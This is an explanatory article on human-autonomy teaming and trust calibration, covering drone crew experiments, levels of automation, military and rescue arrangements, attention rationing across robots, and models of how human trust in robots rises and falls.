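# Human-autonomy teams and the cost of miscalibrated trust

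## What are human-autonomy teams and trust calibration?

A human-autonomy team consists of one or more people and one or more partly self-directed machines that depend on each other to finish a shared task. The machine may be a robot, drone, automated vehicle, air-defence system or software alone. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in the machine matches its actual reliability. Researchers also use the term for the process of improving that match. The subject belongs mostly to human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, and many of its examples come from aviation and the military.

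In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) studied simulated drone crews of three people, or two people and a program. Each crew flew missions of up to 40 minutes, with 11 or 12 ground targets to photograph. The navigator planned the route, the pilot controlled heading, altitude and airspeed, and the photographer operated the camera. (Real crews also have three roles, which Creech Air Force Base lists as pilot, sensor operator and mission intelligence coordinator.) In the crews with a program, it served as the pilot. The US Air Force Research Laboratory had built it on a computer model of human cognition.

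The crew communicates only by text chat. For each target, the navigator sends the pilot the details, the pilot and the photographer agree on an altitude and airspeed that suit the camera, and the photographer reports whether the picture came out. The crew is a team because each member depends on the others to do the job. Cooke and colleagues contrast this kind of team with supervisory control, in which the machine does the task and a person monitors it and steps in when needed. A human-robot team is a human-autonomy team whose machine has a body and acts in the physical setting of the task, as a search robot does inside a damaged building.

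Crews with the software pilot scored about as well as crews with a novice human pilot, although the program's flying score was lower, at 608 points against 765 out of a possible 1,000. The program also had trouble with ordinary typed English, so the experimenters gave the human crew members a template for their messages. In four missions it stopped responding, even to crews whose messages were clear and on time. A navigator working with such a pilot has to form some expectation of it, and may expect too much or too little.

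### Team member or tool?

Definitions of teaming vary in how much they require of the machine. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* requires at least one human and one autonomous agent, each with a distinct role and working towards an objective. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a literature review, reserves the term for the most interdependent kind of collaboration, which must also involve social bonding. The software pilot easily meets the first definition but probably not the second.

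Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, explain the difference between a tool and a teammate with two machines that a fighter pilot might depend on. The pilot readily sets a heading on the autopilot because it does one rigid, predictable thing that is easy to check. The same pilot would recoil from flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted human wingman. The pilot's life depends on both machines, but relying on the drone means giving up control and believing that it will help when needed.

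From this contrast Lyons and colleagues derive five requirements for a machine teammate:

- agency, meaning the capability and authority to act by its own decision
- communication with the people on the team
- messages that let people understand what the machine intends to do
- shared mental models, meaning a common picture of the task, the division of labour and each member's strengths and weaknesses
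- interdependence between human and machine

The drone crew's software pilot met some of these better than others. It flew the aircraft itself and answered messages, but crews that included it tended to ask for information more than they volunteered it. Good human crews send information before anyone asks.

Agency also separates autonomy from automation. Automation carries out a narrow task that its designers programmed in advance, while an autonomous system has some authority to direct its own actions and can respond to situations its designers did not foresee. Lyons and colleagues concede that all machines are ultimately algorithms, so the distinction depends on who is judging. In one survey they describe, about a third of workers who used "intelligent" technology regarded it as a teammate.

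Many researchers think that "teammate" is the wrong word. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined computers as partners and Douglas Engelbart imagined them as extensions of a person who stays in control. Ben Shneiderman, the most vocal critic of the teammate metaphor today, sides with Engelbart and prefers the term "supertool". In *Can AI Make the Team*, published by Communications of the ACM, computer scientist Oren Etzioni says it is a mistake to call AI a partner because the word attributes human qualities to a machine when only its answers matter. Sarkar (2023) objects that talk of "collaboration" with AI takes credit away from the people whose labour the system depends on.

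Other critics object that machines lack robust mental models and have little self-awareness, according to *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post on the forum of a human factors society. The usual reply is that handlers work in teams with search-and-rescue dogs, which also lack human cognition. The US military wants machines as "trusted partners", but Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, judged the systems of that year to be "still largely tools and not true teammates". Bruni et al., who build such systems for work like aircraft maintenance and missile defence, find the debate "quite sterile" and propose the term "sidekick" instead. The debate continues in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in a journal's June 2026 issue.

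The label does seem to affect how people behave. In an earlier experiment, Cooke and colleagues told half of their crews that the pilot was a computer and the other half that the pilot was a person at another site. The pilot was a person in every crew. Navigators and photographers who believed the pilot was a computer gave it more suggestions, liked it more, and reported less workload in later missions. Team scores hardly differed (256 points against 259). The experiment compared "computer" with "human", not "tool" with "teammate", so it does not settle the dispute, but it does show that a description alone can change how people treat an equally able pilot. For calibration, interdependence matters more than the label, because a photographer waiting for the right altitude depends on the pilot whatever the pilot is called.

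### Trust, reliance and reliability

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to failure. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopted this definition, and later work on operators who supervise machines from a distance, such as *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, still starts from it. Trust requires both uncertainty and vulnerability. If the photographer could predict the pilot's every move, or lost nothing by a missed picture, the photographer would not need to trust the pilot.

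Lee and See divide the grounds for trust into three. *Performance* is what the machine does, including its record, such as whether the software pilot has held the agreed altitude on previous targets. *Process* is how it works. A navigator who knows that the program handles templated messages better than free text has reason to trust it with the first and doubt it with the second. *Purpose* is why the designers built it, and whether they intended it for the present job. Operators can judge this only if somebody has told them what the designers intended.

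People also use one ground for trust to infer another, for instance when they conclude from a run of good flights that the program must work in a sensible way. Trust based on a single ground tends to be volatile. A navigator who knows only the pilot's record has little other reason to trust the pilot after the first bad mission.

Reliance means delegating a task to the machine, accepting its output or leaving it unchecked. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect the choice.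 So when an investigator finds that an operator left a machine unchecked, trust is only one possible explanation for that reliance.

The National Academies committee observed that many studies concerned with performance define trust as reliance on the machine or compliance with it, and counted this practice among the obstacles to progress. The practice is understandable because a button press is far easier to log than an attitude, but researchers who define trust this way cannot ask whether trust caused the reliance.

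Reliability is a property of the machine alone. It is the probability that the machine does a given task correctly under given conditions, so a reliability figure has to specify both the task and the conditions. The software pilot was presumably less reliable when people typed freely than when they used the message template, and a single figure for "the reliability of the drone" would hide that difference.

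### Calibration, resolution and specificity

The two basic errors are overtrust, which is trusting a machine more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust, which is trusting it less than its reliability warrants. Some researchers write both as inequalities between probabilities. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", but the newer word is safer because the National Academies committee cites evidence that distrust is a separate state of mind, not just low trust.

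Trust can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong in the situations where people need it to be right. Suppose a software pilot reaches the right altitude on 95 out of 100 targets in calm air and 65 out of 100 in gusts, and half of all targets fall in each kind of weather. A photographer who always expects it to reach 80 out of 100 is right overall, but overtrusts the pilot by 15 percentage points in gusts and undertrusts it by 15 in calm air.

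Lee and See use the term *resolution* for how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes. In the example, reliability varies by 30 points and trust does not change, which is the poorest resolution possible. People seem to differ in their resolution. Lee and See mention several studies in which some participants' trust changed substantially with the automation's capability while others' changed relatively little.

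*Specificity* is how closely a person's trust is tied to particular functions of a machine or particular moments. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function to a different degree, for example the pilot's flying more than its reading of chat messages. With low functional specificity, one overall impression covers everything. A navigator with high temporal specificity lowers her trust when the pilot falls silent in the middle of a mission and raises it again when the pilot recovers, while a navigator with low temporal specificity adjusts only to long-term changes. Specificity matters in practice because operators usually have to decide whether to leave one function alone for the next minute, and rarely whether the machine is good in general.

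### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Overtrust and undertrust describe attitudes, while other terms describe what people do with automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted this behavior into four categories, including use, misuse and disuse. *Use* is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead operators to monitor badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse, often caused by false alarms.

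Lee and See give examples of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Overtrust tends to produce misuse, and undertrust tends to produce disuse, but there are exceptions to both. An overloaded photographer may doubt the pilot's altitude but accept it without checking, which is misuse without overtrust.

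Parasuraman and Riley's remaining category, *abuse*, covers designers who automate functions, and managers who install the automation, without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is left with whatever the automation does not cover, and misuse and disuse become more likely. Konaev and colleagues use "abuse" more loosely, for excessive reliance by users. The older meaning is more useful when things go wrong, because it recognizes that an operator's apparent error of trust may have begun with a design or budget decision.

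### The claim about cost

*Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) states that poor trust calibration between people and robots means low performance at a minimum and, at higher levels, causes human injury or critical task failures. The claim appears in the abstract without a citation. The paper's experiment, an online rescue game, records whether players accept a robot's map and does not test the claim.

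Nor do they define the three costs, which need definitions before anyone can sort real cases:

- **Performance loss:** the team finishes its task, but more slowly, less accurately or with more effort than the same people and machine would have needed with well-calibrated trust.
- **Injury:** someone suffers bodily harm or dies, whether a member of the team or a bystander.
- **Critical task failure:** the team does not achieve the purpose of the task, or achieves the opposite, as when an air-defence crew shoots down an aircraft of its own side.

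The last example also belongs under injury if people were aboard. Perkins and colleagues place injury and task failure above performance loss but do not rank one over the other.

Read strictly, "at a minimum" means that every case of poor calibration reduces performance at least somewhat. That cannot be true of every single occasion, because a navigator who overtrusts the software pilot does no worse on a day when the pilot happens to work. The claim is more plausible over many occasions, but it is still an open question. *When robots reshape teams*, a study of simulated search and rescue, found that mission commanders trusted the navigator less when the team included a robot. These teams found 4.2 victims on average, compared with 4.7 for all-human teams, but with so few teams the difference was not statistically significant. The study also measured only how much the commanders trusted,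 not whether the lower trust was a mistake.

The word "causes" needs just as much care, because an unreliable machine does damage by itself. When the software pilot went silent in those four missions, the crews' scores suffered although their messages had been clear and on time. The machine caused that loss, and better calibration could at most have helped the crews notice the silence sooner and work around it.

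## How are mixed human-robot teams organised?

Anyone who forms a human-robot team has to settle who holds each role, who can make or veto decisions, how many machines one person oversees, how control passes between person and machine, and how much time there is to step in. These choices can limit what people are able to do when they doubt a machine. For example, a photographer who doubts her crew's software pilot can ask it to confirm its altitude, but she can't take the controls because the people who set up the crew gave her no way to do so.

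### Approval and veto

Engineers usually describe the division of authority with a ten-level scale. Sheridan and Verplank drew up the original in 1978 for undersea robots, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). In paraphrase, the levels are:

1. The machine offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The machine offers a complete set of options.
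3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears about it.
10. It acts on its own and ignores the person.

At level five, the machine acts only if the person approves, while at level six it goes ahead unless she vetoes the action in time. If she is distracted, the machine therefore waits at level five but acts at level six. Military writers call the first arrangement "in the loop" and the second "on the loop". Supervisory control starts at about level six.

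An operator can use a veto well only if she has time to judge whether to stop the machine. Suppose a machine waits 10 seconds before acting, and its operator needs 4 seconds to notice the alert and 15 to examine the evidence. She has the authority to stop the machine but cannot find out in time whether she should, so she has to rely on the trust she already had in it. A veto also stops the machine without telling it what to do instead. The National Academies committee recommended research on "directability", the ability to influence what a teammate does, alongside the more familiar work on how machines can explain their actions.

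Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can have a high level of automation at one stage and a low level at another. For example, a radar may find and classify aircraft without help while a person makes every decision to fire.

Some critics object that a single scale makes it seem as if more automation must always mean less human control. It is also unclear how much the scale predicts. After twenty years of realistic simulator studies of people running complex industrial processes, Jamieson and Skraaning report that human factors models were of little use for predicting performance there. The levels are useful for stating who may do what, but they are a poor basis for forecasting how well a team will do.

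### Five working arrangements

**Air defence.** Patriot battery crews moved from manual to supervisory control as the US Army automated the system. The computer tracks objects by radar, classifies them and ranks the threats, while a tactical control officer and an assistant watch the tracks from a van. In semi-automatic mode the officer must order each engagement (level five). In automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it (level six). Under US doctrine, a "cease fire" order prevents further shots but lets missiles already in flight continue, while "hold fire" also destroys those in flight. The crew has to decide whether to believe the computer's classification, and against a ballistic missile they may have a minute or less. Believing a wrong classification can result in fratricide, an attack on their own side by mistake, while doubting a correct one lets the missile through.

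**Crewed aircraft with uncrewed escorts.** The US Air Force is developing jet drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly with its fighters. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to one of them, a YFQ-44A built by Anduril, and its software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force did not say which manoeuvres or tasks, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, so the test shows that the arrangement can work but gives little evidence of how well.

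The pilot gives orders in this form because it is nearly impossible to fly a second aircraft by hand while also flying a fighter, managing its sensors and assessing threats. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* gives the example of a pilot who assigns the drone to watch for and engage enemy air defences while going after enemy fighters. The pilot starts relying on the drone when they turn to the fighters. If the drone then misses a missile site, nobody is covering it. But a pilot who keeps checking on a drone that is doing fine gives the enemy fighters too little attention.

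The YFQ-44A drone ranks high on the autonomy scale for flying but low for firing weapons. When it fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target in July 2026, the Air Force kept human oversight of the weapon's release, according to a summary in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, which buys the service's aircraft. This is consistent with The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*, which reported in 2022 that generals expected people to keep the decision to use lethal force for the foreseeable future.

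The person in charge also changes during a flight. Slides from AFLCMC describe the drones as "Battle Managed" in teams, "Not 'Flown'", and divide control by role. Maintenance staff launch the drone. Air traffic control or the drone's own software, under monitoring, handles it near the airfield, and several kinds of platform can command it in combat. Command centres track it throughout. In an earlier test, an operator on the ground sent instructions to the other prototype, the YFQ-42A, for more than four hours, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force's CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026). Each new commander takes over a drone that someone else has been monitoring, and needs to know what it has been doing.

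**Search and rescue.** Rescue crews mostly drive today's ground robots by remote control. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, expect future robots to have some freedom in how they pursue a mission's goals, for instance by searching a building on their own. The operator of a remote-controlled robot relies mainly on its cameras and sensors, while the operator of a more autonomous one also relies on its choice of where to look. With either kind, somebody must decide whether to treat a room as clear because the robot found nothing. Relying on a wrong report can leave a victim behind or send a firefighter into gas. If the crew rejects a correct one, people search the room again, which takes time and exposes them to the danger that the robot was supposed to spare them.

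In some industrial assembly cells, a worker and a robot arm share a workspace, with the arm lifting or holding a part while the worker fits it. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, allows several safeguards, including sensors that slow and stop the arm as a person comes closer and limits on the arm's force so that contact does not injure. Human reactions are too slow to be the main protection. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so if the sensors and brakes need half a second to stop the arm, the worker covers 0.8 metres in that time. The system has to begin stopping the arm before the worker is that close, with an extra margin for the arm's own movement. The arm stops automatically, but the worker decides whether to reach into its path. A worker who wrongly relies on it to stop may lose a finger,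 while one who waits for a complete standstill every time slows the line.

**Automated vehicles.** A safety driver sits at the wheel of a test vehicle and watches the road while the software drives. When a hazard appears and the car has not yet braked, the driver must decide whether to wait for it to brake or take over. Waiting too long risks a crash, but taking over too readily interrupts the test and can surprise the traffic behind.

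A remote operator may have much less control than the name suggests. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, said in 2024 that its cars can request help from remote staff with an unusual scene, such as a confusing road closure. The staff answer questions or suggest a path, but the software keeps control of the car. They have to decide whether the software has interpreted the scene correctly. If they confirm a wrong interpretation, the car may drive somewhere it should not, and if they reject a correct one, it may stay stopped and block the road.

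| Arrangement | Who has authority | Machines per person | Moment of decision | Wrongly relying | Wrongly refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence crew | Officer approves each shot, or crew can veto automatic fire | One system, many tracks | Computer classifies a track as hostile | Fratricide | Enemy missile gets through |
| Fighter with uncrewed escorts | Pilot sets the task, software flies, a person controls weapon release | One in the October 2026 test | Pilot assigns a task and turns to another | Threat goes uncovered | Pilot loses attention or leaves the drone idle |
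| Search team with ground robots | Operator drives the robot, or assigns a search and can intervene | One under remote control, more with autonomy | Robot reports nothing in a room | Missed victim or injured rescuer | Repeat search, with delay and exposure |
| Robot-arm cell | Worker runs the job, and safety system can stop the arm | Usually one | Worker reaches into the arm's path | Injury | Slower production |
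| Safety driver | Driver can take over at any time | One | Hazard appears and the car has not braked | Crash | Needless takeover |
| Remote assistant for a taxi | Assistant advises, software drives | Several, one request at a time | Car asks about an unusual scene | Car acts on a wrong reading | Car blocks the road |

Mixed human-robot teams differ in whether they have a safe default action. Stopping a robot arm is nearly always safe, so its designers can let both the worker and the sensors stop it. Stopping a car is usually safe, though less so in a fast lane. An air-defence crew has no safe default, because holding fire and firing can both kill people, so a crew told to "be cautious" still doesn't know which error to risk.

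### Changing the robot's freedom during a mission

Under *variable autonomy*, a team adjusts how independently the robot acts as the situation changes, and either the person or the robot can start the adjustment. Webb and Hunt recommend that the team agree beforehand on a "concept of operations", a document that states who is responsible for what and under which conditions control will shift.

They illustrate the idea with two extremes. A slow rover that maps an empty building can have full autonomy if the team trusts it, since little depends on its choices. An unreliable drone near civilians should drop to a lower level of autonomy, with either a person taking control or the drone handing it back. They also consider a robot that is watching a target building when a civilian needs help to evacuate. The robot should pass that decision to a person, even if it has been working perfectly, because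 the choice involves values and someone has to be accountable for it.

Changing the level of autonomy reduces how much trust the task requires, so nobody's trust has to change. Webb and Hunt count this as one way of "satisficing" trust, or keeping it good enough for the job. An operator who trusts a drone to cross an open field but not a crowded street can let it fly itself across the field and then steer it across the street, though somebody has to be ready to steer. The framework is a proposal, and Webb and Hunt acknowledge that the measures of trust it would use to trigger changes in autonomy need more evidence.

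People need time to take back control from a machine. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car starts to stop itself. This works because the car can keep driving for those ten seconds and then stop if the driver doesn't respond. A robot that hands over control at the moment it gets into trouble gives its operator no such time and has no fallback.

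Handover becomes harder still with several robots. Smoke that blinds one robot's camera will probably blind the others nearby, so a rule that lowers autonomy in smoke would return all of them to the same operator at once. If communications fail, however, the operator may want control and be unable to take it. Tom's Hardware lists how drones would keep operating when instructions cannot reach them among the questions the Air Force still has to answer.

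### Trust at short notice

A concept of operations takes time to write, and emergency crews may first encounter a robot on the day they need it. They begin with *swift trust*, the provisional trust that members of a newly formed team extend to each other so that they can start work. The term comes from research on temporary groups of people. Crews who have not seen the robot perform base this trust on their circumstances, what they have heard about the robot or its owner, how it looks and moves, and their own tendency to trust.

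Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, studied this kind of trust with 22 people in a former department store in Bristol. Twenty were members of the public, one was a police officer and one was a firefighter. Each played a firefighter checking a burnt building for gas leaks with two small wheeled robots, one marked red and the other blue. The participant used a tablet to scan ten codes on imaginary gas pipes. Five codes showed a safe valve and earned one point. The other five showed damage, and the participant had to call a robot over and wait ten seconds while it inspected the pipe, which earned five points. Two experimenters secretly drove the robots, which appeared to be autonomous.

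For half the participants, the robots stopped responding from the third minute to the sixth. The tablet displayed a warning about a possible communications problem, and anyone who called a robot saw a message that it was unavailable, while the robot continued its route. Afterwards, these participants reported significantly less trust than those whose robots had always responded. They also took longer, averaging 8 minutes 28 seconds compared with 6 minutes 15 seconds. Yet they completed about as many joint inspections, apparently because many went back to the damaged pipes once the robots responded again.

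The extra time is weak evidence that lost trust hurts performance, because the outage prevented joint work for three minutes. The fall in trust may also have been reasonable, since the robots had just proved less reliable than they seemed and a well-calibrated person would have trusted them less. One participant said that trust recovered to about half because the robot could "suddenly cut out for a large period of time".

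The interviews show that people had little information for judging the robots. Some trusted them because a university had brought them or because they looked like little Mars rovers, and one participant dismissed them as toys. During the outage, some blamed a signal fault, some thought the robots had more important work, and others called them rude or selfish. Several were sure that one robot was faster, although the two had identical hardware and moved at about the same speed.

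Participants did more joint inspections with the blue robot than with the red one, but they did not necessarily trust it more. The blue robot happened to go round the room in the same direction as most people, so it was usually nearer, and most participants said they chose it for that reason. The number of calls to each robot was therefore not a reliable measure of trust.

Webb and Hunt accept that a team formed on the spot has little chance to agree on rules for control. They suggest that fields such as the emergency services and defence adopt standard rules, so that a firefighter who meets an unfamiliar robot at least knows when it will hand back control and how to take it.

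### Why one operator must ration checking

People often justify autonomy as a way to let one person run several machines. The Air Force based its planned fleet of 1,000 drones on having two for each of 500 advanced fighters, according to the Congressional Research Service. Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, also gave a planning number of up to five per fighter, as reported in Defense Daily's *USAF Examining 'Trade Space' for Number of CCAs Deployed*. By January 2025 the service believed one fighter could control more drones than it had previously thought, and with simpler autonomy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA development*. Tests have used small numbers of drones. In December 2025 the US Navy had a virtual F/A-18 direct two real target drones against two simulated enemies, as described in Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for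 Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*.

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can run at once the *fan-out*. In its simplest form:

fan-out = (time a robot can work alone + time it then needs from the operator) ÷ time it needs from the operator

If each robot works alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one operator can manage 60 ÷ 10, or six, robots. This number, called the fan-out, assumes that the robots never need help at the same moment and that the operator has no other job. A pilot who can spare only a third of her attention could manage two robots.

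Fan-out accounts only for the attention needed to keep the robots working, and checking whether their reports are correct takes additional attention. Suppose each of six robots reports one room clear every minute, and reviewing the video from a room takes 20 seconds. Each minute of reports would take two minutes to check. Even an operator who did nothing else could review only half the rooms, and she would have to rely on the robots for the rest whether or not she trusted them.

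The operator can still choose which robot to check. Say she has time to check one of two robots in each round, and a check always catches an error. Robot A is wrong in 2 rounds out of 100, while robot B, which is working in smoke, is wrong in 20. If she always checks B, she misses 2 errors in 100 rounds. She misses 11 if she divides her checks evenly and 20 if she always checks A. An operator who expects both robots to be right 89 per cent of the time has the correct average but no reason to favour B, so she needs trust with good resolution to allocate her checks well.

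If an error by A would do more than ten times as much harm as an error by B, she should check A despite its better record. Similarly, the National Academies committee noted that it can be right to rely on a machine that does a task worse than a person if this frees the person for something more important.

Attention is harder to ration when machines fail, because dealing with failures uses it up. In the Bristol experiment, participants whose robots stopped responding sent the two robots about 35 messages on average, compared with about 12 for the other participants. Their sessions were longer, but they still sent roughly twice as many messages per minute. Many of those messages were repeated calls to a robot that could not answer, sent when the participant could have been scanning other pipes.

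Knowing beforehand what a machine will do can save some of this attention. Konaev and colleagues discuss a military supply convoy in which soldiers drive the lead truck and driverless trucks follow. RAND researchers estimated that this arrangement would put 37 per cent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. The soldiers in front cannot watch every truck behind them, so they need to know before they set off what a truck will do when it meets an obstacle. They can then keep their attention for the obstacles it cannot handle.

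## Why do people trust machines too much or too little?

*More Than a Feeling*, a study of trust between people and robots, separates three layers of trust. *Propensity to trust* is a person's general attitude to automation. *Initial learned trust* comes from what the person has heard about a particular machine, and *dynamic learned trust* comes from using it. For example, soldiers who lead a convoy of driverless trucks have some opinion of the trucks before they set off, and they may revise it as the trucks cope or get stuck behind them. People can make errors at every layer, and experience corrects these errors less well than one might expect.

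### Expectations before first use

A machine's reputation can decide whether anyone uses it. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes SWORD, a weapons robot that arrived in Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. Their doubts may have been well calibrated, since unexpected movement is dangerous in an armed robot, but leaving it unused also kept them from learning whether it had improved. Undertrust can persist in this way because people who avoid a machine don't see how it performs, whereas those who overtrust one are exposed to failures that might correct their trust. At the other extreme, a bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts.

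Product names also create expectations. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, naming each system but not its maker. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The figure was 33 per cent or less for each of the other names, including "Super Cruise", the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving. Some drivers had presumably heard of Autopilot in the news, so the survey does not isolate the effect of the name itself.

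Evidence on advertising is weaker. A 2026 survey of over 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries found that two-thirds thought advertising overstated what driver-assistance systems can do, according to The Business Times' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety*. Thirty per cent of the specialists named misunderstanding or misuse of these systems as the leading safety problem. The Italian brake maker Brembo paid for the survey, which didn't measure what drivers themselves believe after seeing an advertisement.

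Training can deliberately raise trust. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, published in War on the Rocks, describes military pilots learning to trust cockpit information as well as interpret it. Hancock and colleagues want training that encourages trust in specific robots, from the start of design through field use. That would help when soldiers don't use a reliable robot, but it would make matters worse for a crew that already trusts its machine too much, as in the Patriot units where trusting the system was part of the culture. The War on the Rocks article recommends teaching operators a machine's limitations as well as its capabilities, which could correct both too much trust and too little.

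### How much the robot itself matters

Hancock and colleagues collected 29 studies of people and robots, published between 1996 and 2010, to find out what influences trust most. Ten had usable correlations and eleven had usable experimental comparisons. The average correlation between trust and all the factors together was a moderate 0.26, and the average experimental effect was a fairly large 0.71 standard deviations. If trust follows a bell curve, an effect of that size means the average person in the higher-trust group trusts the robot more than about 76 per cent of the other group do.

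| Factor | Correlation with trust (r) | Experimental effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, overall | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Robot's performance, such as reliability | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Robot's attributes, such as appearance and proximity | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Environment, including team and task | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Person | 0.09 | −0.02 |

Performance has the highest figure in both columns, which is encouraging because trust ought to follow reliability. But a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in trust (0.34 squared). The experimental figure for performance comes from only two studies, while the figure for attributes comes from eight. The attributes figure should worry designers more, because a friendlier face or a closer position can raise trust without making the robot more reliable.

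The low figures for the person are also hard to interpret. Only two experiments contributed to the −0.02, and Hancock and colleagues warn that the shortage of studies may explain the lack of an effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Human Personality and Robot Acceptance in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which personality predicts whether people accept robots, although people can accept a robot and still misjudge it. Hancock and other researchers updated their meta-analysis in 2021. According to a summary in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, they again found that the robot's characteristics mattered more than the person's, but factors such as satisfaction with the interaction now had a significant effect too. Satisfaction may be a result of trust as much as a cause of it.

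Nearly all the studies in the 2011 analysis measured trust once, with a questionnaire after the interaction. They can show that people trust a reliable robot more, but not how trust changes after each success or failure.

### A model of learning from success and failure

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent a person's trust with two running totals. One total, α (alpha), stands for good experiences with the robot, and the other, β (beta), for bad ones. The totals define a Beta distribution, a probability curve that lies between 0 and 1, and the model's prediction of trust is the average of that curve:

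trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight to β. Both weights and both starting totals vary from person to person. The starting totals represent the person's expectations before first encountering the machine, so someone who has heard good things about it starts with a larger α.

Suppose a navigator starts with both totals at 50, and so with trust of 0.50. She adds 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, the weights in one of Guo and Yang's illustrations. Ten successes and one failure then produce these values:

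| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| After 1 success | 70 | 50 | 0.58 |
| After 5 successes | 150 | 50 | 0.75 |
| After 10 successes | 250 | 50 | 0.83 |
| After 1 failure | 250 | 100 | 0.71 |

The failure lowers trust to slightly below its level after four successes, and the robot needs another 13 successes to bring it back to 0.83. Unequal weights are only part of the reason. If the navigator also added 20 for a failure, her trust would still drop to 0.78 and take five successes to recover, because trust near the top of the scale has more room to fall than to rise. The effect of the weights is clearest at the start, when trust is in the middle of the scale and a success raises it by 0.08 while a failure lowers it by 0.17.

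With enough experience, trust in the model settles at a fixed level. If r is the robot's reliability, s the weight of a success and f the weight of a failure, that level is:

long-run trust = rs ÷ (rs + (1 − r)f)

With equal weights this is simply r, so the person ends up well calibrated. With weights of 20 and 50, however, trust in a robot that is 90 per cent reliable settles at 0.78, and trust in one that is 70 per cent reliable settles at 0.48. Our navigator would undertrust both robots however long she worked with them. (This assumes that trust of 0.78 means expecting success 78 per cent of the time, and people who rate their trust on a scale may not mean that.)

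Guo and Yang tested the model on records from 39 people who each completed 100 trials in about an hour. The participants steered four simulated drones with a joystick and checked the drones' images for threats, with help from a detector that was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. They rated their trust after every trial. The model used each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang had adapted them to use only the detector's record, not the operator's behaviour. In general, the detector's failures affected trust more than its successes did.

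The model fitted most participants well, but Guo and Yang identified "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low. Four people reported almost no trust whatever the drones did, so more experience with a good machine would probably not have raised their trust.

In a team, trust can also spread from person to person. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams with several people and robots. A team member compares a colleague's trust in a robot with her own and adjusts her totals, even if she has not worked with that robot. The model assumes that colleagues report their trust honestly, but even honest colleagues can mislead each other. For example, two of them may base their opinions on the same bad mission, which a third then counts twice.

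The order of events makes no difference in Guo and Yang's model, so one failure followed by ten successes also ends at 0.71. Order does seem to matter to real people. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, published in 2025, reports an experiment in which the automation's initial reliability affected how much participants trusted it, but their trust did not follow later changes in reliability. Their performance did rise and fall with the automation's reliability, and they received immediate feedback on it.

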